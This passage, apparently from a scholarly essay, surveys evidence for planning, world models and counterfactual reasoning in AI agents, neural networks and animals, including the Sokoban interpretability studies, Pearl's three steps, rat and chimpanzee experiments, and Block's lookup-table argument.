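The symbol ~ means that the agent samples from a range of possibilities, so it can imagine several futures from the same start. During training, the agent learns to match its imagined descriptions to the ones it gets from observation. It can then proceed without observations, repeatedly choosing an action and imagining the next situation. The rest of the agent receives the same kind of description either way, so it can do anything with an imagined situation that it can do with a real one.

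Agents use such a model in at least two ways. MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, searches through possible actions in its model before each move. Agents in the Dreamer series, developed by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, mostly use theirs for training. They simulate long sequences of actions and results to improve both a rule for choosing actions and an estimate of future reward. According to Chu and colleagues, agents that learn or plan through simulation, including recent versions of Dreamer, have matched or beaten model-free agents in Atari games, in the control of simulated bodies and in Minecraft.

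A trained Dreamer agent acts by applying the rule it has learned, without needing to simulate anything. Its choices are then closer to habit than to planning, even though it acquired the habit by simulation. The same could be true of rats. Gillespie and colleagues found that replay did not predict a rat's next choice, but replay could still contribute to good choices by improving a map or a set of stored values for later use. A Simons Foundation (2021) article about their study similarly suggests that replay might still help with planning by updating a map of important behaviours. An experimenter who looked for simulation only just before each choice would miss it in a Dreamer agent too.

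### Giving an agent a simulator

An agent with a simulator also needs to know when to use it. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let nine models that process language and images try actions in a simulator before taking them. The four tasks were crossing a frozen lake without falling in, finding a place in a building, moving objects with a robot arm, and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The simulator was an exact copy of the task, so its predictions were always right.

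The models varied widely in how often they used it, and few of them benefited:

| Model | Tasks in which it used the simulator | Success without access | Success with access |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.6% | 35% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 53% | 40% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7% | 20% | 20% |

GPT-5 did improve at two of the tasks, from 77% to 89% on the frozen lake and from 6% to 14% at Sokoban. But when Qian and colleagues required models to simulate before acting, average performance fell on every task. Models often kept simulating the same actions without making progress, or tested only the plan they already preferred. The researchers suggest that an agent should simulate several different options and compare them, as the loop above requires.

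GPT-5 never used the simulator on questions about pictures, where the simulator was a video generator. All nine models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better, but the results show that a system can have access to an accurate, explicit world model and gain almost nothing from it. This is a problem for the claim that explicit representation is sufficient for intelligence, unless the claim also requires the system to use the representation well.

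Other agents use a language model to write simulations. Before each action, the model describes what would happen if it took each of several options, rates the results and picks the best. Researchers usually test whether this helps by comparing the agent with one that writes no descriptions. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that this comparison also removes a lot of text about each option, which might help even if the predictions in it were useless. The study therefore keeps the rest of the planner fixed and includes shuffled simulations as a control. As its title indicates, it treats the written simulations as restatements of what the model already knows.

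Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizing the Future*, found that a model can learn to write convincing simulations without learning to predict. When they trained a small language model on examples of look-ahead only in the last stages of training, it produced descriptions of the future in the right format, but they were often wrong. They got better results by introducing such examples earlier and then rewarding accuracy. The model had to state its probability of success, *q*, and part of its reward was

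I − (q − I)²

where I is 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed. A model that gives itself a 90% chance earns 0.99 if it succeeds and −0.81 if it fails, so false confidence is costly. Another part of the reward depended on whether events it had predicted actually happened. The resulting agent did better than agents trained in other ways at searching for information and at mathematics.

### A planner inside a Sokoban network

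Sokoban has also provided the clearest evidence of planning in a network without a separate simulator. The player can push boxes but not pull them, so one wrong push can make a puzzle unsolvable. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues trained a network to play it by model-free methods, rewarding it for success without giving it a world model or training it to predict. The network still played as if it planned; for example, it solved more puzzles when it had extra time before its first move.

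Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside a network of this design. They say that an agent plans if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the results. They trained linear probes to predict, from the network's activity, the direction from which the player would next step onto each square of the board and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. The probes predicted these directions far better from the network's activity than from the board alone. Together, the predictions formed connected paths from boxes to targets.

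As the network computed, some of these paths grew forwards from boxes and others backwards from targets. In some puzzles, the network first represented a short route that wouldn't work and then replaced it with a longer one, which suggests that it was evaluating its plans. In another test, the player had to stand still for the first five steps of each of 1,000 puzzles. The decoded plans became more accurate during the wait, though nothing on the board had changed.

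To find out whether the plans affected behaviour, Bush and colleagues designed 200 puzzles in which the player could take a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. The network normally chose the short route. They then altered its activity to represent a plan that avoided the short route and started along the long one. When they altered the last layer, the player took the long route and solved the puzzle 98.8% of the time, and pushed the box along the long route 80.6% of the time. Changes of a similar size in random directions had the same effects in 27.8% and 4.1% of cases. The experimenters changed the content of a plan and the network carried out the new one, which is the kind of evidence that the studies of replay lack.

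*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes part of the mechanism in another network of the same design. The network's memory consists of many grids, called *channels*, each laid out like the board. A high value on one square of a "right" channel means that the player will push a box right when it is on that square. Researchers can therefore read much of the plan without a probe.

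The connections between these channels build the plan. One set of weights copies activity from each square of the "right" channel to the next square on the right, which amounts to a rule that pushing a box to the right moves it one square that way. Other weights allow a path to turn a corner. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values that stop a path from passing through the obstacle. These values can also spread back along the path and erase its last few steps, so another path can take over. If two paths conflict, the stronger suppresses the weaker.

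Taufeeque and colleagues tested this account by erasing what 59 channels had stored about paths, so that the network had to recompute their values from its current view of the board. The share of puzzles it solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing 37 of these channels, chosen at random, reduced it by 41.3%, while erasing 37 channels outside this group reduced it by 10.5%. The researchers also used their understanding of the mechanism to extend the network's abilities. It had learned on boards ten squares wide, but after they made the weights that extend paths 1.4 times as strong, it solved a puzzle on a board forty squares wide.

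The network extends many paths at once instead of following the five steps of the loop one at a time, and it extends the paths that start from targets backwards. The board also stays in view, so the network never has to store the puzzle's layout. But it still has the essential parts of simulation, which no engineer designed: it represents positions that the boxes haven't reached, connects them by a rule about what pushes do, abandons paths that fail and acts on those that remain.

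### Looking ahead in chess and verse

Jenner and colleagues had found signs of something similar in chess a little earlier, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). They studied the neural network within the program Leela Chess Zero that suggests a move without searching through continuations. They used positions with one best line of play that is hard to find without considering future moves. They replaced the network's activity for individual squares and measured the effect on its choice of move. Replacing the activity for squares that pieces would reach only later in the best line had unusually large effects, so information about future moves was helping to determine the present one.

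Jenner and colleagues didn't test whether the network compares different lines. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found evidence that it processes several lines and that it uses information about positions up to seven moves ahead. How much it looks ahead depends heavily on the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that the network's learned preferences can override look-ahead when it selects a move, so the quality of a move doesn't prove whether the network looked ahead.

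Language models write one word at a time, but rhyming seems to require some preparation. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported that when Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming verse, it represents a possible rhyming word for the end of the next line before it starts that line. They also found that this representation affects what the model writes. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) reports an independent replication in models with public weights.

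It is less clear how common such planning is. *What's the plan?* (2026) distinguishes forward planning, in which the model represents the target word early, from backward planning, in which the target influences the words that lead up to it. For example, a model about to answer "elephant" has to write "an" first. The study tested 23 models and could change both the target and the words before it by adding a signal to the models' activity. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) found that information about the rhyme was often present at the end of the line in three families of models, but that only Gemma 3 27B used it there. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found that planning increased with size in the Qwen 3 models, but found no backward planning in their couplets.

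Differences in method may explain part of this disagreement. Adding a signal shows that a model can respond to it, but not that the model relies on such a signal without the intervention. Choosing a rhyme in advance also requires less planning than solving a Sokoban puzzle. To rhyme, the model must represent a goal and write towards it, as the fly steers towards its goal, but it need not represent the intermediate steps in advance.

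Models now use unwritten reasoning for much more than rhymes. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. A month earlier, Wang and colleagues had found that this ability closely tracks improvements in the first stage of training. Engineers can also encourage it. *Thinking into the Future* (2026) reports that training a network to work several steps ahead in its internal states before writing its next symbol raised its accuracy on standard Sudoku puzzles from 15% to 35%. Some of those internal states seemed to combine several possibilities at once, which is hard to do in a written list of steps.

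### Whether "explicit" and "implicit" fit

Surveys of AI often call a world model explicit if it is a separate simulator and implicit if it is not. Oh defines an explicit world model as one that learns how the environment changes and can generate imagined sequences for planning. An implicit one captures regularities that help with prediction, but has no separate part that takes a state and an action and returns the next state. By that definition, the Sokoban network's world model is implicit.

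The network's plan is explicit in the sense used here because other parts of the network read the path channels directly, and changing those channels changes the moves. The rules that extend a path are implicit because they exist only in the weights, where nothing in the network can look them up. The same is true of a Dreamer agent, whose simulator is also a network. The agent can read each predicted situation but not the rules that produced it. Both resemble the tide predictor in this respect.

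The surveys' labels therefore describe how engineers have divided up a system more than what information the system can read. The division still matters in practice because a separate simulator returns a prediction for any action, including one the agent would never choose. The Sokoban network's path channels represent its currently predicted moves, and the network has no input for testing a different push.

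## Counterfactual inference: working out what would have happened

A separate simulator can predict the result of any action, such as whether a driver will be on time tomorrow if she takes the other road. But it can't necessarily answer counterfactual questions about the past, such as whether she would have been on time this morning if she had taken that road. The answer depends on the actual traffic that morning.

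The computer scientist Judea Pearl divides causal reasoning into three levels. At the lowest, a system knows which events tend to occur together. At the middle level, it can predict the effects of an action. At the highest, it can use what happened in a particular case to work out what would have happened in that same case if something had been different.

### Pearl's three steps

Suppose a gardener gives a tomato plant X doses of fertiliser, and Y is the number of kilograms by which its crop exceeds the average for unfertilised plants. Everything else that affects the crop, such as soil and insects, goes into U, which the gardener can't observe and which averages 0. The crop is then

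Y = X + U

The gardener gave one plant a single dose and got a crop of 3. To find out what it would have produced without fertiliser, she can use Pearl's method, which has three steps, as Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues explain in *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025):

1. Infer the hidden circumstances from what happened. Here U = Y − X = 3 − 1 = 2.
2. Change the action and leave the circumstances alone, so X = 0 and U is still 2.
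3. Recompute the outcome, which gives Y = 0 + 2 = 2.

The gardener knows nothing about a new plant's circumstances, so her best guess for U is 0. If that plant gets no fertiliser, her best guess for Y is also 0. The first plant, by contrast, would have done well even without fertiliser, because its conditions were unusually good.

Sometimes the outcome fits several values of U. The gardener then has to weight each value by its probability given what she saw. If f is the rule that produces the outcome, x and y are what happened and x′ is the changed action, then

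P(outcome would have been y′ | x, y) = Σ P(u | x, y)

where the sum runs over the values of u for which f(x′, u) = y′.

A forward simulator can be perfect and still lack what this calculation needs. Suppose that U is 2 for half the plants and −2 for the others. In garden A, the crop is always X + U. In garden B, the soil that suits fertilised plants is bad for unfertilised ones, so the crop without fertiliser is −U:

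| U | Crop with one dose, both gardens | Crop without, garden A | Crop without, garden B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2 | −2 |
| −2 | −1 | −2 | 2 |

In both gardens, a fertilised plant has an even chance of producing 3 or −1, and an unfertilised one has an even chance of producing 2 or −2. A simulator that gives these probabilities makes the best possible forecasts in either garden. As long as U stays hidden and each plant gets only one treatment, no experiment can distinguish the gardens. Yet a fertilised plant that produced 3 would have produced 2 without fertiliser in garden A and −2 in garden B. The world models that Richens and colleagues extracted from their agents consist of probabilities of this kind, so they wouldn't determine what the plant would have produced without fertiliser.

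A system that answers a counterfactual question must represent how particular hidden circumstances combine with each action, not only how likely each result is. It must also record what it did and what followed, and keep the imagined outcome separate from the real one. *World Models* (2026), a survey of AI research, describes the same requirement for artificial agents. The agent has to infer the random influences behind the events it observed and reuse them when it imagines a different action, whereas an ordinary simulator draws new ones each time it runs.

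If nothing is hidden or random, the first step is unnecessary. A chess player who wonders what would have happened after a different move only has to remember the position and play the game forward from there. Many apparent tests of counterfactual inference in animals and machines are of this easier kind.

### Regret in rats

People feel disappointed when an outcome is worse than they expected, but they feel regret when they also realise that a different choice would have turned out better. Regret therefore seems to require a comparison with something that didn't happen.

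Steiner and Redish (2012), in *The Road Not Taken*, recorded activity in rats' orbitofrontal cortex, a frontal brain area that helps evaluate outcomes. When a rat reached a feeding site and found no food, the activity that represented a reward there declined. The cells then represented the reward at the site where the rat would have found food. If the rat worked out from the empty feeder that the food must be elsewhere, it was doing a simple version of Pearl's first step. But a rat planning to try the other site next might show the same activity.

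The same two researchers later designed a task called Restaurant Row to separate regret from disappointment. Four rats ran around a ring with four feeders, each with a different flavour of food. When a rat reached a feeder, the pitch of a tone indicated how long it would have to wait. The rats had only an hour to collect food, and each had a fairly stable limit on how long it would wait for each flavour. A rat made a mistake when it skipped a wait shorter than its limit and then faced one longer than its limit at the next feeder.

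After such mistakes, rats tended to pause and look back towards the feeder they had skipped. They were more likely than usual to accept the long wait, and then finished eating in about 15 seconds instead of 25. Cells in the orbitofrontal cortex and the ventral striatum strongly represented the place where the rat had turned down the better offer. The researchers compared these cases with two kinds of bad luck, in which the rat had either accepted the good offer before meeting the bad one or sensibly skipped one bad offer and then met another. Neither produced the same combination of looking back and brain activity.

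The rats had heard the tone for the offer they skipped, so they already knew what waiting would have brought. They had a rejected option to remember but no hidden circumstances to infer. A simpler process, learning from missed rewards, might also explain much of their behaviour. When an animal finds out that an action *b* it didn't take would have brought a reward *r*, it can update the stored value of that action:

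Q(b) := Q(b) + α[r − Q(b)]

This is the model-free learning rule applied to a missed reward instead of a received one. It doesn't require the animal to recall the earlier decision, as the rats' brains apparently did, so the recordings suggest something more than model-free learning. But the researchers didn't alter this activity to test whether the rats' next choice would change.

The behaviour is also hard to interpret because people do the opposite. In similar tasks described in *Vicarious Trial-and-Error Is Enhanced During Deliberation in Human Virtual Navigation*, human volunteers who had just skipped a good offer were less likely to accept a poor one, and they paused less often. *Mice learn to avoid regret* distinguishes such immediate effects from learning to avoid situations that lead to regret. An animal could learn to avoid such situations by lowering the value of whatever it did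 just before the mistake, without working out what else it could have done.

The experiments are therefore good evidence that rats represent an option they rejected, and weaker evidence that they compare it with what they got. The experiments don't show that rats make counterfactual inferences in Pearl's full sense.

### The forked tube

In 2016, Jonathan Redshaw and Thomas Suddendorf tested how apes and young children deal with possible futures, rather than alternative pasts. They held a reward above a tube shaped like an upside-down Y, then dropped it in. The reward could fall from either exit, so the only way to be sure of catching it was to put a hand under each. According to *Do Asian elephants plan for mutually-exclusive outcomes?* (Hope, Dittakul and colleagues, 2025), four-year-olds covered both exits immediately and consistently, while two-year-olds and great apes covered only one.

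In *Can chimpanzees conceive of mutually exclusive future possibilities?*, Redshaw and Suddendorf (2024) report that five of the 14 primates in their studies covered both exits without having seen anyone do it. All five later went back to covering one. Redshaw and Suddendorf conclude that these animals hadn't understood that covering both exits guarantees success.

Other researchers thought that chimpanzees might find it awkward to cover both exits at once. In a follow-up study, chimpanzees covered both on 24.4% of trials when the experimenter dropped two rewards into two tubes at once, but on only 3.4% when a single reward might fall from either tube. The movement does seem difficult, but that can't be the only problem, because the chimpanzees made it about seven times as often when both rewards were certain to fall.

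Engelmann, Völter and colleagues (2023), in *Chimpanzees prepare for alternative possible outcomes*, gave fifteen chimpanzees two pieces of food each, on two platforms. A human competitor dropped a stone that would tip one platform and make its food roll away, but the chimpanzees could hold the platforms steady. They held both on 73% of trials when the stone fell through a forked tube, compared with 49% when it fell through a straight tube that threatened only one platform.

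Redshaw and Suddendorf reply that half the time the chimpanzees protected both platforms for no good reason, so this behavior needn't reflect reasoning about possibilities. The second exit might also have drawn attention to the second piece of food. A chimpanzee could then have protected both pieces because it wanted both.

The original test avoids that objection because it uses only one reward, and a newer version produced better results. Warren, Pilgrim and colleagues reported in *Chimpanzees spontaneously prepare for mutually exclusive possibilities* (2026) that 11 of 21 chimpanzees covered both ends of a U-shaped tube at least once when first tested alone. Four did so on at least half of their 18 trials, and one on all of them. Chimpanzees covered both ends more often after they had taken the test in pairs, perhaps because competition made them try harder. Hope and colleagues gave a similar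 test to twelve elephants, and only one covered both openings consistently, though elephants have to cover both with a single trunk.

One chimpanzee never missed, so it is hard to argue that the whole species is incapable of this. But a chimpanzee could put a hand under each exit without considering that the food can come out of only one. Redshaw and Suddendorf accept that some children may do the same.

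Success on this test is at most evidence of foresight, because the animal has to prepare for a future event, not reconsider a past one. One ability can also be present without the other. Seed and Dickerson, in *Future thinking*, describe an experiment in which a toy mouse could go down either branch of a forked slide. Few children aged three to five put out two mats to catch it, but the children could say where the mouse would have been if it had gone the other way. Their answers didn't require Pearl's first step, because they could see where both branches led. Even so, failing to prepare for two outcomes doesn't show that a child, or an ape, can't think about an alternative to what happened.

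### Kanzi's imaginary juice

Kanzi was a bonobo who communicated with people by pointing to symbols. In *Evidence for representation of pretend objects by Kanzi, a language trained bonobo*, Bastos and Krupenye (2026) tested whether he could keep track of things that weren't there. An experimenter pretended to pour juice from an empty jug into two transparent, empty cups, then pretended to pour the juice out of one (Scientific American, *Do apes have an imagination?*). When asked where the juice was, Kanzi pointed to the other cup more often than expected by chance.

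Live Science's *Kanzi the bonobo could play pretend* reports that Kanzi also located a pretend grape in 68.9% of trials. When he could choose between real and pretend juice, he took the real juice 77.8% of the time, so he probably didn't believe that the empty cups contained any. But this doesn't show that he represented the pretend juice, because an ape that saw only one full cup and one empty one would choose the same way.

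The biologist Daniel Povinelli suggests that Kanzi may only have noticed which cup the experimenter hadn't touched. Bastos and Krupenye say they excluded the main alternative explanations. If they are right, Kanzi could represent a situation that he knew wasn't real and update it as the game went on. Counterfactual inference requires the same separation between real and imagined states. But Kanzi didn't have to use an outcome to infer something hidden, predict a future event or learn from a reward he had missed. The evidence also comes from one ape, who had decades of unusual training and died in 2025.

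### Counterfactual questions for language models

Hidden circumstances are easier to include in a test for a language model than in one for an ape, but many tests called "counterfactual" don't include any. Vashishtha and colleagues criticise two common types. One changes a number in a familiar problem and asks the model to solve it again. The other describes all the causes of an event and asks whether it would still have happened without one of them. Both give the model all the information it needs, so it can work forwards from the changed facts.

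A model can answer some counterfactual questions from patterns in text. For example, people have written so much about what would happen without gravity that a model could give a good answer without working anything out. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) used open-ended questions that require following the effects of a change through several interacting processes. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the six models tested, but all six were far from perfect. The models did better on scientific and technical scenarios, where the consequences often follow from stable mechanisms.

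Vashishtha and colleagues used short computer programs with a hidden input to make all three of Pearl's steps necessary. One program takes a number x and a hidden whole number r from 2 to 8. If x is above 15, it returns x + r when r is below 5, and x × r otherwise. If x is 15 or less, it returns r − x. Suppose the program returned 23 when x was 20. Only r = 3 fits, so if x had been 10, the program would have returned 3 − 10 = −7.

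In some programs, several values of r fit the result. If the program here returned only the last digit, a result of 0 for x = 20 would mean that r was 5, 6, 7 or 8. The last digit for x = 21 could then have been 5, 6, 7 or 8, and a model would have to list all four to get full marks.

Vashishtha and colleagues also asked the same questions with r revealed, so that a model only had to run the program again. For o4-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, accuracy was 25–40% lower when r was hidden. The share of hidden-input questions that models got exactly right depended heavily on the type of program:

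| Model | Simple branches | Loops | Three hidden numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 4% | 42% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 61% | 47% | 59% |
| o4-mini | 76% | 74% | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14% | 3% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on worked answers | 59% | 2% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained by reward | 68% | 8% | 36% |

Models usually went wrong in the first step. Some assumed an arbitrary value for the hidden number, and others divided the problem into unnecessary cases. Some tried every possible value, which is valid but takes a lot of computation. Larger Qwen models calculated more accurately, but they weren't consistently better at following the three steps.

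The last two rows of the table show the effect of training on programs with simple branches. Training models to copy a stronger model's worked answers helped with similar programs but not with loops. Rewarding correct answers helped with every type of program, and also with word problems about everyday purchases with a hidden fee. The rewarded models followed Pearl's steps most reliably, and many of their remaining mistakes were calculation errors. This suggests that they learned a general method and not just what answers to one type of question look like.

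These models all date from 2024 and 2025, and the best current ones reason about code much better, so the scores are probably out of date. Comparing hidden and revealed inputs is still useful because it isolates the step that distinguishes a counterfactual from a forecast.

According to *Better Think Thrice* (2026), that step might be hard to learn partly because models train mostly on factual questions and answers, which don't determine what the answer would be if the facts were changed. But models can learn it from the right data. In *Counterfactual reasoning*, Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025) studied a task much like the tomato example and found that transformers, the networks behind language models, can infer the hidden noise in an observed case and apply it to the altered one.

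The third step can also fail, even when nothing is hidden. *GlobeBench* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 20 models could predict the effect of an action on software, games and other environments, given the full history. GPT-6 Astra did best, getting 50% of 1,632 tasks right. When the action also changed things not named in it, as when cancelling one order alters a stock count elsewhere, the average success rate across all the models was only 5%. A model with this weakness could infer the hidden circumstances perfectly and still be wrong about what would have happened.

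### Whether cognition begins with counterfactuals

In 2020, Andrew Corcoran, Giovanni Pezzulo and Jakob Hohwy proposed that cognition begins with counterfactual processing. Their proposal is part of active inference, which applies the free energy principle to behaviour. How strict this criterion is depends on what "counterfactual" means.

*On the Minimal Theory of Consciousness Implicit in Active Inference* (Whyte, Corcoran and colleagues, 2024) uses the word "counterfactual" broadly. In its account, a reflex needs only a set point and an action that restores it, whereas choosing between sequences of actions requires "some form of counterfactual computation over future observations". The agent predicts what it would observe under each plan and favours plans whose results are close to what it prefers, easy to interpret and informative about the world. These predictions belong on the middle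 level of Pearl's ranking because they are forecasts, which an agent can make without working out what would have happened in a past case.

In this broad sense, the proposal draws a reasonable line between correcting errors and planning. The thermostat and Watt's governor fall below it, as does *E. coli* unless evidence emerges that it compares plans. The Sokoban network is above it, and the mice whose brains predicted the next port to light up may be too. However, an animal whose choices fit the mathematics of active inference may not compute any forecasts, since it can be a model of its environment without having an internal model that it uses to make predictions.

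Even the broad sense of counterfactual inference may be too strict a requirement for cognition. Nobody has shown that the fly with its compass, or Baerends's wasp with her memory of each nest, compares plans before acting. Anyone who denies these animals any cognition needs to explain why remembering and using facts about absent things doesn't count.

Requiring counterfactual inference in Pearl's sense would set the bar for cognition far too high. None of the experiments with rats, chimpanzees or Kanzi clearly required an animal to infer hidden circumstances and hold them fixed while changing an action. Animals may be able to do this in situations that nobody has tested, but a theory of where cognition begins shouldn't depend on that. Rats can learn a maze without food and use what they learned when they become hungry, which shows some of the flexibility that Coelho Mollo associates with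 intelligence. It would be odd to put rats below the threshold for cognition and a network that solves regression problems above it.

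## Digital computers: programs, stored data and lookup tables

Engineers can inspect every number a computer stores, which neuroscientists cannot do with a brain. But inspection doesn't show which of those numbers are representations, or which process uses them as representations. A chess position, the rules for moving the pieces and the instructions of the program that plays the game may all be stored as numbers in the same memory.

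### The queen that came out too early

Dennett reported that the designer of a chess program said of a rival program, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because an opponent could usually count on chasing that queen around the board, but nothing in the rival program had that content. In *Inexplicit Information*, Cummins (1986) asks where the information might be and imagines several versions of the program, which he calls CHESS.

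In the least puzzling version, the information appears only while the program is running. CHESS generates the goal of deploying its highest-rated piece under certain conditions, which usually arise early in the game, when that piece is the queen. The code never mentions early queen moves, but the running program creates the goal "deploy the queen". Cummins concludes that we should look for representations in the running system rather than in its code.

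Information can also be implicit in the *flow of control*, the order in which a program carries out its instructions. Suppose a program for finding faults in circuits checks the capacitors only after confirming that the power supply works. Once it reaches the capacitors, an engineer can infer that the power supply is fine, even if the program has stored no record of this. Similarly, a chess program might consider its pieces in ascending order of value, reaching the queen only if no move with a lesser piece scores well enough. If the scoring favours aggressive moves, which are hard to make in the opening, the program will often reach the queen too soon.

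Other information is partly in the surroundings. Cummins describes directions to his house that use only turns and landmarks, such as a blue station wagon parked opposite. Nobody could locate the house from these directions without following them, on the ground or on a detailed map. Similarly, CHESS might have weak tactics for controlling the centre of the board, and good opponents might tend to answer them in similar ways until only the queen can protect the program's knights. The early queen moves would then result from both the program's tactics and its opponents' replies.

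Finally, the program might contain the rule "if it is early in the game, deploy the queen". According to Cummins, CHESS only executes this rule and does not represent it, although the rule looks explicit because a programmer can read it. A rubber band likewise stretches when someone pulls it, without representing any rule about stretching.

### Program and data

If the rule is stored on a disk, something must read it. Often this is an *interpreter*, a program that reads another program's instructions and carries them out. The file containing CHESS is data for the interpreter, just as the position on the board is data for CHESS. CHESS itself never reads the file. Engineers could also build the same player directly into circuits, and it would make the same moves without a stored program.

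It therefore matters which process reads the symbols, not where they are. Suppose a programmer moves the advice about the queen into a separate file, which CHESS reads before each move. Its play might not change at first. But with some further programming, CHESS could now compare this advice with other advice, count how often it lost after following the advice, and delete it.

Cummins bases his test for knowledge or belief on this difference. The system must contain a representation that it can use as a premise in reasoning and that is open to revision in light of evidence. He presents these as necessary conditions, not as a complete definition.

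The test is stricter than measures of explicitness based only on how easily a process can read a state. By those measures, the angle of the arms in Watt's governor is explicit, because the valve responds to it without any computation. The angle fails the test because the governor never combines it with other information to reach a conclusion.

### Applying the test

Rule-based *expert systems* imitate a specialist's judgement with many rules of the form "if this condition holds, take this action". Cummins imagines one called FIXIT, which diagnoses faults in appliances. Its working memory might contain the entry "toaster doesn't start". FIXIT can use this entry with any rule whose condition matches it, and can replace it after a further check, so the entry passes the test. The rule "if the appliance doesn't start, find out if it is plugged in" fails the test if it is an instruction in FIXIT's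 program, as the rule about the queen does.

Even if FIXIT stored that rule in its memory, it would lack the novice's belief that an unplugged appliance won't start. The novice has to work out from this belief that the plug is worth checking, which takes longer. But the novice can also use the belief to infer that a toaster that has just started must be plugged in, or to stop a child from using the toaster by unplugging it. The rule about what to check supports neither use. Cummins therefore rejects the usual view that the rule and the belief are the same knowledge in two forms.

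A chess engine that searches ahead stores the position, uses it to generate and evaluate moves, and updates it when the opponent moves, so the position passes the test. During a search, the engine uses positions that haven't occurred in the same way. But the rules for how pieces move are usually built into the code that generates moves. If the players agreed on a new move for the knight, the engine would continue to generate the old ones until somebody rewrote that code. The value of each piece is an intermediate case, because the engine reads it whenever it evaluates a position, but in many engines the value can't change during a game.

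A trained network's weights are also stored numbers, and the software that multiplies them uses them as data. The network itself does not read them, just as CHESS does not read its own code. The network's later layers respond to the activity that the weights produce from a particular input. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, likewise look for a language model's representations in this temporary activity rather than in its more permanent weights.

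The Othello network's record of the board does well by this standard, because the network uses it to work out which moves are legal and updates it with each new move in the transcript. The network's weights change in response to evidence during training, but a separate program makes the changes, and the network can't use a weight as a premise.

A language model can, however, turn some of the information in its weights into text it can reason with. When it writes down a fact while answering, the sentence becomes part of its input, and it can then draw conclusions from the sentence or correct it.

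### A machine that only looks things up

Programmers sometimes replace a calculation with a *lookup table*, a list of inputs and their outputs. *GAZP vs. GLUT* gives the example of multiplying two whole numbers from 1 to 100. A program can calculate the product each time or look it up in a table of all 10,000 answers stored in advance.

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block uses this idea to argue against behavioural definitions of intelligence. The best-known behavioural standard is the Turing Test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Block imagines programmers listing every conversation that could be typed in an hour and in which one side replies sensibly, perhaps as an imaginary Aunt Bertha would. When the judge types a remark, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks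 one at random and prints the next sentence. After the judge's next remark, it finds those that begin with all three sentences, and so on. A smaller version stores a tree with only one reply to each remark the judge could make.

The table could also imitate the timing of a person's replies. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, points out that it would have to include a time for each character. A program that divided 40,803 by 203 as quickly as it added 347 and 702 would reveal that it was not a person.

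Such a table would be unimaginably large. With 26 letters and a space, the number of possible remarks of just 100 characters is

27¹⁰⁰ = 10^(100 × log₁₀ 27) ≈ 10¹⁴³

Most possible remarks are gibberish, but a person can respond sensibly to gibberish, so the lookup table needs an entry for every one. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, and a table with one entry per atom could cover remarks of only about 55 characters.

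Block's estimate counts only meaningful sentences of twenty words. He assumes, admittedly arbitrarily, that there are 10¹⁵ of these and that an hour-long test would use 100 of them, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations. If the machine has one fixed reply to each remark, only the judge's 50 sentences can vary independently, which still leaves 10⁷⁵⁰ conversations.

Block concludes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers thought of every clever remark it makes. He compares it to a man who plays two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man would play brilliantly, but his play would not be evidence of his own intelligence.

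If Block is right, whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it. This supports the proposed criterion's focus on internal processing, but not its choice of explicit representation. Block rules out one kind of processing without requiring any other, and he imagines intelligent Martians whose psychology works very differently from ours. He thinks the lookup table lacks a "richness" of information processing, which may have something to do with general principles of learning and problem solving, but he says he can't be more specific. A system might have that richness without an explicit world model.

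The table also shows why explicitness should not be equated with easy access. Each reply is a stored item that the machine can retrieve without working anything out. But if an entry contains "it's raining", the machine can't use that sentence to conclude that the street is wet, and will mention a wet street only if a programmer put it in another entry. Evidence about the weather wouldn't change the sentence either. The machine keeps a record of the conversation, but uses it only to find the next entry. On Cummins's test, the machine has no beliefs about the weather.

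### Whether the table proves anything

Block argues that the table counts against behaviourism even if nobody could build it, because behaviourists offered an account of what intelligence is, and a merely conceivable exception is enough to refute such an account. He adds that the machine might even be physically possible if matter were infinitely divisible, since the whole store might then fit into a space the size of a human head.

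Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, accepts that the machine is conceivable, but asks what a judge could learn from a real test. If a machine can handle fewer than half of all possible conversations, the probability that it will handle more than 75% of *k* randomly chosen ones is less than e^(−k/16). That limit is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and about 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000. A table small enough to exist would cover only a negligible share of possible conversations, so a machine that passes almost certainly generates its replies in some more compact way.

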